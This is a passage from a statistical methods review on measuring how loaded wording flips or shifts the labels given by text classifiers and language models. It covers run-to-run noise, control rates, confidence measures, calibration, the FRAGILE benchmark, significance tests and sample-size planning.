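Rounding can make a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A server also handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds. According to the Thinking Machines post quoted by Willison (2025), answers vary mainly because the load on the server changes, and the batch size changes with it. The differences in the model's scores are usually tiny,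 but they can decide which label wins if two are almost tied. The effect is larger when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a rounding difference in the first few words can change the rest of the reasoning.

Keeping conditions fixed removes the problem, at least for classifiers that testers run on their own machines. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and found that an identical run reproduced every score to the last bit. Classifiers that process texts in batches add blank filler to the shorter texts, and changing the amount of filler alone changed about 10% of labels. All of those changes occurred in models based on GPT-2, and none in the BERT-style classifiers. The GPT-2 models had the filler on the left, so more filler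 moved every word to a later position.

In a framing test, inserting a phrase makes a text longer, which can change the filler for that text and for others in its batch. A tester might then blame the phrase for a flip that the filler caused. Running each text by itself avoids this.

A simple rerun can also miss the noise altogether. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, for models compressed to 8-bit numbers, repeating a run with the texts in the same batches changed no answers, but rearranging the batches changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of them. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted their server with identical settings, between 0 and 22 of 2,400 decisions changed, depending on the model and how they had compressed it. For one version they compared three separate starts, and the pairs differed on 4, 22 and 22 decisions,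 so a tester who compared only one pair could have found 4 changes instead of 22.

Even 22 in 2,400 is under 1%. Muki and Owolabi's neutral controls flipped 4.4% of labels in Nigeria and 12.2% in Cameroon, so harmless rewording probably accounts for most of the background flips there. To separate the effect of rewording from that of batching, a tester can run the originals twice, with the batches rearranged, and count the flips before making any edits.

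### Subtracting the control rate

If neutral edits flip 10 of the 200 reports in the worked example, the control rate is 5% and the excess flip rate is 15% minus 5%, or 10 percentage points. Muki and Owolabi give this quantity for individual words but call it a confidence shift. For instance, their value of 54.44 for "violating human rights" in Cameroon is the flip rate of 66.67% minus the control rate of 12.22%, and involves no confidence scores.

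An excess of 10 points is a net figure, so the number of reports that flipped under the framing edit alone could be anything from 20 to 30. Framing may have flipped 20 reports and noise the other 10, but that is only one possibility. If 7 of the 10 reports that flipped under the neutral edit also flipped under the framing edit, then 23 flipped only under the framing edit and 3 only under the neutral one, a difference of 20. If no reports overlap, the numbers are 30 and 10, and the difference is again 20.

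Subtraction also assumes that the two causes of flips add up, when in fact a label that has already flipped because of instability can't flip again because of framing. If the causes are independent and neither undoes the other, the control rate $c$ and the framing effect $e$ combine as

$$\text{observed rate} = c + e - ce$$

If the observed flip rate is 15% and the control rate is 5%, the formula gives an $e$ of 10.5%, close to the 10 points from subtraction. If the observed rate is 50% and the control rate is 30%, the formula gives 28.6%, but subtraction gives only 20 points. Subtraction is therefore a good approximation only when the classifier is stable.

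Sometimes one change undoes another. Blagojevich and Sunderland moved a nine-billion-parameter model to different serving software, which changed 8 of its 2,400 decisions. Compressing the model within the new software changed 51. Doing both changed 47, fewer than compression alone.

The controls should also come from the same classifier and the same reports. Muki and Owolabi's pooled control rate for Cameroon averages over models whose rates ranged from 0% for AfroConfliBERT to 26.7% for Llama. Condemning phrases flipped 17.5% of Llama's labels, so its excess over its own control rate is negative. It would be odd if condemnation made a model more stable. Llama's control rate comes from only 15 pairs, compared with 40 for the condemning phrases, so chance or a difference between the two sets of reports could explain the result. A published excess is therefore hard to interpret without the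 two rates used to compute it.

### Classifiers that never flip

For the classifier that answers "Battles" to every text, every term in the flip-rate sum is zero. Subtracting the control rate does not change this, because the control rate is also zero.

Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, found a similar problem when they tested programs that identify which of seven encryption methods produced a file. One program was a simple rule based only on file size, and its answers never changed when they altered the files' contents. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was more accurate but changed 76.1% of its answers. Someone choosing by flip rate alone would have picked the less accurate program. Kasa and colleagues guarded against this by dropping the 22 of their 180 classifiers whose accuracy was too close to guessing before they measured stability.

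An accuracy threshold removes a classifier that always answers "Battles", but it can miss one that bases its answer only on the actor's name. If most reports about a certain rebel group describe battles, such a classifier will often be right, and inserting "unprovoked" or "brutally" will never change its answer. It would pass both the accuracy check and the framing test even though it ignores what happened.

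Testers can detect a constant classifier by making edits that should change the label. If a tester changes "residents demonstrated in Djoum" to "residents burned down shops in Djoum", the correct label under ACLED's rules changes from Protests to Riots, while the actor and the place stay the same. The classifier should label both versions correctly, a standard that Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency. Checking only the edited version would count the constant classifier as correct whenever an edit turned a report into a battle.

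| Classifier | Flip rate when the label should stay | Both versions right when the label should change |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "Battles" | 0% | 0% |
| Looks only at the actor's name, which the edits leave alone | 0% | 0% |
| Follows the codebook perfectly | 0% | 100% |

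## Measuring shifts in confidence

A flip rate counts all flips equally and misses shifts in confidence that leave the label unchanged. Most classifiers also give a probability or another confidence score, and the change in that score shows how much an edit affected the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier gives three reports the following probabilities before and after an edit.

| Report | Battles | Violence against civilians | Riots | Flip? |
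|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% → 55% | 8% → 43% | 2% → 2% | No |
| B | 50% → 48% | 48% → 50% | 2% → 2% | Yes |
| C | 60% → 60% | 30% → 10% | 10% → 30% | No |

Report A keeps its label, but that label loses most of its lead, so a second small edit could flip it. Report B's labels were almost tied, so a shift of two percentage points changed the result. The flip rate counts only B, although the edit affected A far more.

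### Four measures of movement

The simplest measure is the change in the probability of the original label. The tester has to track that label even if another becomes more probable. In Report B, the top label has a probability of 50% both before and after the edit, so comparing the top probabilities would show no change.

The margin is the original label's probability minus the highest probability among the other labels. A negative margin means the label has flipped. The margin falls from 82 points to 12 in Report A, and from 2 to −2 in Report B.

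Both measures miss Report C, where probability moved from one losing label to another. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the labels, ignoring their signs. If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ before the edit and $q_k$ is its probability afterwards,

$$L_1 = \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

When probability shifts from one label to another, L1 counts it twice, once as a decrease and once as an increase, so its maximum is 2. Some researchers halve the sum to get the total variation distance, which has a maximum of 1.

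Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure from information theory, compares the probabilities as ratios:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

| Measure | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the original label's probability | −0.35 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Change in the margin | −0.70 | −0.04 | 0 |
| L1 distance | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence | 0.31 | 0.0008 | 0.22 |

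KL divergence has two drawbacks for framing tests. Its value changes if the tester swaps the original and edited versions, and it becomes infinite when a label's probability falls to zero. If a model answers "Battles" nine times out of ten before an edit and ten times out of ten after it, the KL divergence is infinite but the L1 distance is only 0.2. L1 is the safer default, and it is useful to report the margin as well because it shows how close each report is to flipping.

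### Averages that hide the effect

Suppose the word "unprovoked" lowers a classifier's confidence by 10 points in 50 reports that it labels as battles, and raises it by 10 points in 50 reports that it labels as violence against civilians. The average signed shift is zero, although the classifier's confidence changed for every report. The average absolute shift is 10 points.

Absolute shifts can't be negative, so random movements add up instead of cancelling, and even a neutral change, such as swapping one weekday for another, will produce an average above zero. As with flip rates, the tester therefore needs to compare the result with the absolute shift under neutral controls.

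A third option is to average the change in the probability of the label that the edit should favour. If the classifier divides its probability between only two labels for those 100 reports, the probability of Violence against civilians rises by 10 points in all of them. This average keeps the direction of the effect, and random movements still cancel. However, it requires a probability for every label, and some classifiers give a number only for the label they choose.

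### Where the number comes from

A fine-tuned encoder computes a score $z_k$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Converting scores to probabilities makes movements near certainty look small. With two labels, an edit that reduces the leading label's score advantage by one unit lowers that label's probability from 99% to 97%, from 95% to 87%, or from 60% to 36%, depending on where it started. Only the last of these changes flips the classification. A classifier can therefore appear robust simply because its probabilities are extreme.

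A general-purpose model also uses a softmax, but over its whole vocabulary of tokens (words and pieces of words). If the prompt asks for one letter, the tester can read the probability that the model gives each valid letter as its first token. Some of the probability usually goes to other tokens. For example, a model might give 6% to "B" for Battles, 1% to "V" for Violence against civilians and 93% to words such as "The". The model's raw confidence in Battles is 6%, but Battles gets 86% of the probability assigned to valid letters.

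The choice between raw probabilities and shares can determine whether a model looks reliable. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared the two on small open models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B labelling film reviews, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.891 with the raw probabilities and 0.066 with the shares.

The prompt also affects measured confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four question-answering datasets, the average probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. A framing test should therefore use the same prompt for both versions of a report, and comparisons between models should use the same prompt where possible.

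If token probabilities are unavailable, the tester can ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and use the share of answers that agree to estimate confidence. This works with any service, but it takes many queries and the estimates are noisy. If a model answers Battles 70% of the time, two sets of ten answers to the same text will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 46% of the time.

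The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, as the West African study did. The model then gives its confidence only in the label it chose, so a change from "Battles, 0.9" to "Violence against civilians, 0.9" looks like no shift in confidence. One remedy is to ask for its confidence in every label.

### How coarse written confidence is

Models that state their confidence as a number use very few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked two models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on four text-classification datasets. On 872 film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight values, and more than half of its answers were 95. Averaged over the four datasets, each model's five most common values made up 92% of answers for Qwen3-32B and 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

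More capable models also concentrate their confidence ratings on a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat more efficiently on a scale from 0 to 20.

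Stated confidence may be less informative in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The four prompted models that Muki and Owolabi tested are all in or near that size range. Some models do not reliably give a number. With one wording of the prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies about film reviews.

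In a framing test, the confidence a model writes will often stay at 95 while the underlying probabilities move, then drop to 85 in one step. An average shift of two points could mean that one report in five dropped by ten points and the rest did not change. The tester should print the distribution of shifts and the share that are exactly zero, as well as the average.

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover some of the lost detail by weighting each digit the model could have written by its probability. Suppose the model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, with the second digit certain to be 5. The weighted confidence is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5, or 92. With this method, the number of distinct confidence values from Qwen3-32B rose from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. But the method requires token probabilities, which the researchers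 could not get for Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

### Why the numbers need calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting them by the number of answers:

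$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 75% confidence, of which 70 are correct. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.10.

Uncalibrated confidence scores from different classifiers are not directly comparable. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it stated a confidence of 100, while GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of those where it stated 95. Shifts in confidence are not directly comparable either, because a fall from 95 to 85 could mean a large loss of accuracy in one model and almost none in another.

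Confidence scores from different sources within one model also differ. The following averages are for Qwen3-32B on the four datasets of Merdjanovska and colleagues. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Source of confidence | Answers at the five commonest values | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
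|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the label | 0% | 0.283 | 0.623 |
| Agreement among four samples | 100% | 0.296 | 0.573 |
| Written number | 92% | 0.235 | 0.661 |
| Written number, weighted by digit probabilities | 1% | 0.234 | 0.670 |
| Random number | 0% | 0.223 | 0.482 |

The random numbers have the lowest ECE in the table although they contain no information, so ECE should always be reported with a measure such as AUROC. We also can't conclude that written confidence is generally better than token probability, because when Kim and Kang changed the text before the answer, the source with the lower ECE changed in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset.

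There is less evidence on encoders, and it is older. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites a 2020 result by Desai and Durrett, who found pretrained models such as BERT better calibrated than models without pretraining. We can't infer from that result how the calibration of a fine-tuned encoder compares with that of a prompted model from 2026.

A tester can put two classifiers on one scale by running both on correctly labelled reports, measuring how often each is right at each level of stated confidence, and replacing the stated confidence with that accuracy. This requires correct labels, and not needing them is otherwise one of the advantages of a framing test. The correction may also fail on the edited reports. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that reduced calibration error from 17.6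 to 9.7 points on familiar kinds of question and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones, where the remaining error was still nearly twice as large. If inserting "unprovoked" makes a classifier overconfident, a correction fitted to the original reports will not account for this, so the labelled set should include edited reports.

A tester without correct labels can still compare each classifier's confidence shifts under framing with its own shifts under neutral controls, and count how many framing shifts are larger than nearly all of the neutral ones. This avoids treating a ten-point shift in one classifier as equal to a ten-point shift in another, though it does not make the classifiers' numbers equivalent.

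### FRAGILE

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAGILE, the largest test to measure both flips and confidence shifts. The benchmark contains 24,070 base scenarios, each with a choice between two options: 15,736 conflicts between personal or professional roles, 6,725 United States Supreme Court cases, 1,156 moral dilemmas and 453 medical triage decisions. Each scenario also appears with its options in the opposite order, in case a model prefers whichever comes first.

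Language models rewrote the scenarios in three ways:

- Value-laden narration emphasises one value in the story. "A post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate".
- Time framing describes an option's consequences as immediate or as distant.
- Vividness turns an option into a scene, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

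For comparison, the researchers paraphrased the text by translating it into another language and back. They tested three open models, sampled ten answers to each version and took the majority answer as the decision. The table gives the average flip rates.

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B: framed / paraphrased | Mistral 7B: framed / paraphrased | Qwen2.5 7B: framed / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden narration | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% |
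| Time | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% |

Value-laden narration flipped 36.3% to 47.2% of decisions, compared with 18.0% to 21.5% for paraphrase. Overall, vivid wording did not flip more decisions than paraphrase. Without the paraphrase baseline, a reader would have taken Llama's 17.4% flip rate for vivid wording as evidence that vividness changes its decisions.

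The researchers also split the results by whether the L1 distance reached 0.3. They chose that threshold because paraphrases moved the models by only 0.05 to 0.20 on average. They describe 0.3 as a shift of 30 percentage points between the options, which would be correct if they had halved the sum of the absolute differences. But a halved sum can't exceed 1, and some of their average distances do, so the threshold probably corresponds to a shift of 15 points.

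Vivid wording caused no more flips than paraphrase, but more of its flips involved a large shift in confidence. Flips with a large shift made up 8.2% of Mistral's decisions under vivid wording and 6.1% under paraphrase, compared with 13.2% and 10.1% for Qwen. Under vivid wording, another 14.2% of Mistral's decisions shifted by at least 0.3 without changing the answer, compared with 8.6% that flipped. The published results include no matching figure for paraphrase, so some of that movement may be ordinary instability.

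These splits are less reliable than the flip rates. Two of the paper's tables give different figures for Llama's value-laden flips with a large shift, 30.5% of decisions in one and 20.9% in the other. It is also unclear how the researchers calculated the distances. They describe the distributions as shares of ten sampled answers. With ten valid answers, a flip can have a distance below 0.3 only if at least one version produced a five–five tie. Even a model evenly divided on every decision would produce such flips only about 13% of the time, yet Llama's rate was 20.6% on one set of paraphrases. The distances may instead come from the models' softmax probabilities, which the researchers also computed.

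Three features of FRAGILE's design limit how far its results apply to text classifiers. Its tasks are decisions, and many have no correct answer, so a flip indicates inconsistency but not necessarily error. The researchers also recorded which option each model preferred, then framed the task against it, either by writing the value-laden story to favour the other option or by giving that option the immediate or vivid wording. They did not write the paraphrases to favour either option. Ordinary loaded wording would sometimes support the label a classifier already prefers, so it would presumably cause fewer flips.

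Some frames may also change relevant facts. A language model checked whether the rewrites preserved them, but its scores agreed less well with human scores on this criterion than on any other. In one dilemma that received full marks, the original says that sacrificing a child would prevent a disaster, while the rewrite calls it "the one action" that will, which rules out alternatives the original left open. Time framing has a similar problem in medical triage, because how soon a patient will suffer harm is a proper reason to treat that patient first. It flipped 78.8% of Llama's triage decisions.

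The appendices extend the test to other models. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 30.5% of decisions under value-laden narration, 18.8% under time framing and 7.3% under vividness. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite flipped on 40.6%, 31.5% and 15.8%. Both models are small commercial ones from before 2026. Hwang and colleagues list no paraphrase rates with these figures, so it is unknown how far these rates exceed background instability.

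The result for the larger Llama 3.1 70B is hard to believe. It flipped on 86.1% of decisions on average, whereas two independent random choices between two options would differ only half the time. The rate was also almost the same for all three kinds of framing. The percentages for its stable decisions are also inconsistent, so the result is weak evidence that larger models are more sensitive.

### What the remedies did

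Hwang and colleagues tried several ways of making the models more stable. The table gives the flip rate over all three kinds of framing.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to judge objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Values instruction in the system prompt | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

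The models appeared to become much less stable when asked to be objective or to reason before answering. Asking for reasoning raised Qwen's flip rate to 58.3%. But the researchers note that such prompts also change the models' answers to the unframed scenarios. If they compared framed answers under the new prompt with unframed answers under the old one, they counted the prompt's effect as an effect of framing. Two unrelated sets of answers would produce flip rates close to 50%. A fair test would use the new prompt for both the framed and unframed scenarios.

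Putting an instruction to rely on core values in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message) helped Llama and Qwen but barely changed Mistral's rate. The same kind of instruction had little effect on Llama when the researchers put it directly before or after the scenario.

Hwang and colleagues propose VALIGN, which combines a system prompt of this kind with two changes to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They first ask the model which values guide its decisions and record the resulting activations. During later decisions, they add a vector derived from these activations, then remove the directions in which time framing and vividness had moved the activations most. Changing activations requires access to the model's internals, so users of a closed commercial service cannot use VALIGN. For Qwen, it gained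 less than a point over the system prompt alone.

Greater stability sometimes came with lower accuracy. On the role conflicts, VALIGN reduced Llama's accuracy on framed scenarios by between 4.9 and 14.3 points. Mistral's accuracy under value-laden narration fell by 18.8 points to 42.1%, which is worse than guessing between two options. Qwen's accuracy rose on the same scenarios, and all three models improved on medical triage.

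## How much data a flip rate needs

If 3 of 20 reports flip, the observed flip rate is 15%. The true rate, which the classifier would show on a very large number of similar texts, could still be 5% or 30%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well.

### Exact intervals

Suppose an edit flips none of 20 labels. If the true flip rate were 10%, each label would have a 90% chance of staying the same, and all 20 would stay the same with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. A true rate of 10% is therefore quite compatible with the result. At a true rate of 20%, the probability falls to 1.2%. A 95% interval conventionally puts the limit at 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is the rate $p$ that satisfies

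$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.025$$

The solution, 16.8%, is the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, also called an exact interval because it uses the exact probability of each count. When there are some flips, the interval also has a lower end, which is the true rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%.

| Flips | Texts | Observed rate | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
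|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 3 | 20 | 15% | 3.2% to 37.9% |
| 15 | 100 | 15% | 8.6% to 23.5% |
| 30 | 200 | 15% | 10.4% to 20.7% |
| 150 | 1,000 | 15% | 12.8% to 17.4% |

A tester who sees no flips needs 72 texts to put the upper end below 5%, and 368 to put it below 1%.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

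where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions. In small tests it can give absurd answers. For 1 flip in 20 texts, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, and for no flips it has no width at all, as if the tester had proved that the classifier never flips.

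Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem contain the true value. In simulated tests with 100 questions and a known true accuracy, the 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They accept the method for thousands of questions but advise against it below a few hundred. Flip tests are especially prone to this problem because stable classifiers have flip rates close to zero.

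Bowyer and colleagues also find Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With no flips in 20 texts, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16.1%, so the choice between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson matters much less than avoiding the normal formula.

### Pairing framing edits with neutral controls

A tester usually wants to know whether framing edits cause more flips than neutral controls. If each text receives both edits, McNemar's test can answer this using only the texts that flip under exactly one edit, since the others don't show which edit causes more flips. If the two edits were equally disruptive, each of these texts would be equally likely to flip under either one, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, a p-value below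 0.05 is significant.

Suppose 8 of 40 reports flip under a framing edit and 2 flip under a neutral control. The strength of the evidence for a framing effect depends on how many reports flipped under both.

| | Both control flips also flip under framing | No report flips under both |
|---|---|---|
| Flips under framing only | 6 | 8 |
| Flips under the control only | 0 | 2 |
| McNemar's test, exact p-value | 0.031 | 0.109 |
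| McNemar's test, mid-p value | 0.016 | 0.065 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Fisher's test gives the same answer in both columns because it treats the results as coming from 80 unrelated reports. Muki and Owolabi compared their edits with controls using Fisher's test or the chi-squared test, which makes the same assumption.

The exact version of McNemar's test is stricter than it needs to be. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version gives a false alarm when there is no real difference. Across 9,595 scenarios, the exact version's false-alarm rate averaged 2.0%, although the threshold allows 5%. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which lowers it from 0.031 to 0.016 for the 6–0 split. The mid-p version's false-alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never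 exceeded 5%, and it misses fewer real effects than the exact version.

A p-value doesn't show how large the effect is. For that, the tester needs an interval for the excess flip rate. If $b$ texts flip only under framing, $c$ flip only under the control and $N$ is the number of texts, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

In the earlier example of 200 reports, framing edits flipped 30 labels and controls flipped 10, an excess of 10 percentage points. If 7 reports flipped under both, the interval is 5.2 to 14.8 points. If none did, it is 4.0 to 16.0 points. Both intervals again use a normal approximation. For smaller tests, Bowyer and colleagues provide code for a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing.

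### Several models on the same texts

Testers often run several models on the same texts and pool the results. Suppose six models each label 20 reports before and after an edit, and 24 of the 120 label pairs flip. The flip rate is 20%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 13.3% to 28.3%.

That interval treats the 120 observations as independent, but they come from only 20 reports. A report near the boundary between two categories will probably flip for several models at once. The within-text correlation measures this tendency, from 0 if one model's flip doesn't change the chance that the others flip on the same report to 1 if all six always flip together. If the flip rate is 20% and the correlation is 0.5, a second model flips on 60% of the reports where the first one flipped and 10% of the reports where it did not.

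The design effect shows how much information the correlation costs. Medical researchers use it when they survey patients who share a clinic, as in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*. If $m$ is the number of results per text and $\rho$ is the within-text correlation,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 3.5$$

Dividing 120 by 3.5 leaves about 34 effective observations. Treating the result as 7 flips in 34 gives an interval of 8.7% to 37.9%, almost twice as wide as the first. Adding models would hardly help, because with this correlation even 100 models on the same 20 reports would give only about 40 effective observations.

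The 0.5 is invented, but real design effects can be this large. Miller compared standard errors with and without an allowance for related questions. On MGSM, a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages, this allowance made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The design effect is the square of that ratio, or about 3.5. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the ratio was 3.05 and the design effect about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so researchers have to estimate the correlation for each test.

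### Resampling and regression

Resampling by text, also called a cluster bootstrap, avoids having to choose a value for the correlation. For the test with 20 reports and six models, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 20 reports at random from the original 20, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all six models' results for each drawn report and calculate the flip rate.
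3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates.

*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects models, used this method with 489 groups of questions, each with a shared source. It used the same random draws for every model and condition, which kept the comparisons paired. A framing test can do the same by keeping each report's framing and control results together.

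The tester should resample the largest unit that links the results. If three newspapers reprinted the same agency story, the three reports should be resampled together. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how prompt wording affects models used as judges, drew 250 of its items from 50 search topics. Its conclusions held when the researchers resampled whole topics and documents. They also found that, for two of their four tasks, a script had ignored the field recording each item's source and mislabeled the ordinary intervals it printed.

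Resampling cannot compensate for having few texts. If no label flips, every resample has a flip rate of zero, so the interval has no width. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) is a pilot study of whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. It plans 480 items for its full version, partly because standard errors grouped by item are unreliable when there are few items.

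Mixed-effects logistic regression is an alternative that analyses all the edits and models together. It estimates the probability of a flip for text $i$, model $j$ and edit $k$ as

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{flip}_{ijk})}{1-P(\text{flip}_{ijk})} = \alpha_j + \beta\,\text{framing}_k + u_i$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the model's general tendency to flip, and "framing" is 1 for a framing edit and 0 for a control. The term $u_i$ is higher for reports that flip easily, which accounts for the correlation within texts. The effect of framing is $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1.1, framing multiplies the odds of a flip by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3, for a given model and report. The formula uses the same $\beta$ for every model, so comparing the effect of framing on encoders and prompted models requires an extra term that lets the effect vary.

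Odds are hard to interpret, so the tester should also convert the results to flip rates. If a model never flips, its best-fitting $\alpha_j$ is minus infinity, so ordinary fitting fails. Bayesian fitting with a prior that makes extreme values unlikely avoids this.

### Many comparisons at once

Eight types of edit and six models give 48 comparisons with controls. If framing had no effect, a 5% threshold would still produce 2.4 significant results on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 91%.

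The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 48 would need a p-value below about 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with a limit of $0.05 \times k/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. The largest p-value below its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

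Suppose ten tests give the five p-values below and five others above 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Five results are significant without a correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg, and two with Bonferroni. Bonferroni suits a test with one or two main questions, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through a long list of loaded words for ones worth testing again.

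The tester should name the main comparisons before seeing the results. *MisleadQA* applies a Bonferroni correction to two main comparisons and labels the rest exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a stated group of main tests and excludes the exploratory ones.

Picking the highest flip rate from a long list also exaggerates the effect. Suppose a tester tries 20 words on six pairs each, and every word has a true flip rate of 15%. If the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one word will flip the label in three or more of its six pairs. The tester can check the word with the highest rate on new texts.

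### Planning the number of texts

Suppose a tester expects framing edits to flip 15% of labels and controls to flip 5%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% threshold. Miller gives a general formula for paired evaluations, which for flips becomes

$$N = (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{d-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the expected excess flip rate, 0.10, and $d$ is the share of texts that flip under exactly one edit. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

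| Overlap between the two kinds of flip | $d$ | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every control flip also flips under framing | 10% | 71 |
| The flips are independent | 18.5% | 138 |
| No text flips under both | 20% | 150 |

The overlap is unknown in advance, so 150 texts is the safe choice. With 200 texts, the chance of detection rises to about 90% even without overlap. Using different texts for the framing edits and the controls would require 138 for each, or 276 in total.

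A test with 20 texts would usually miss this effect. The tester would expect three flips under framing and one under the control, but McNemar's mid-p test cannot reach significance with fewer than five texts that flip under only one edit.

Smaller effects need far more data. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7.5% takes about 1,560 texts if there is no overlap. Correlated results also raise the number. If the archive contains three reports of each event and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the original 150 texts become 300. A Bonferroni correction for 48 tests raises the 150 to about 320. Testers often overlook such calculations, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites a 2020 finding that many standard language-processing test sets are too small to detect the effects that papers claim.

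### Choosing which texts to test

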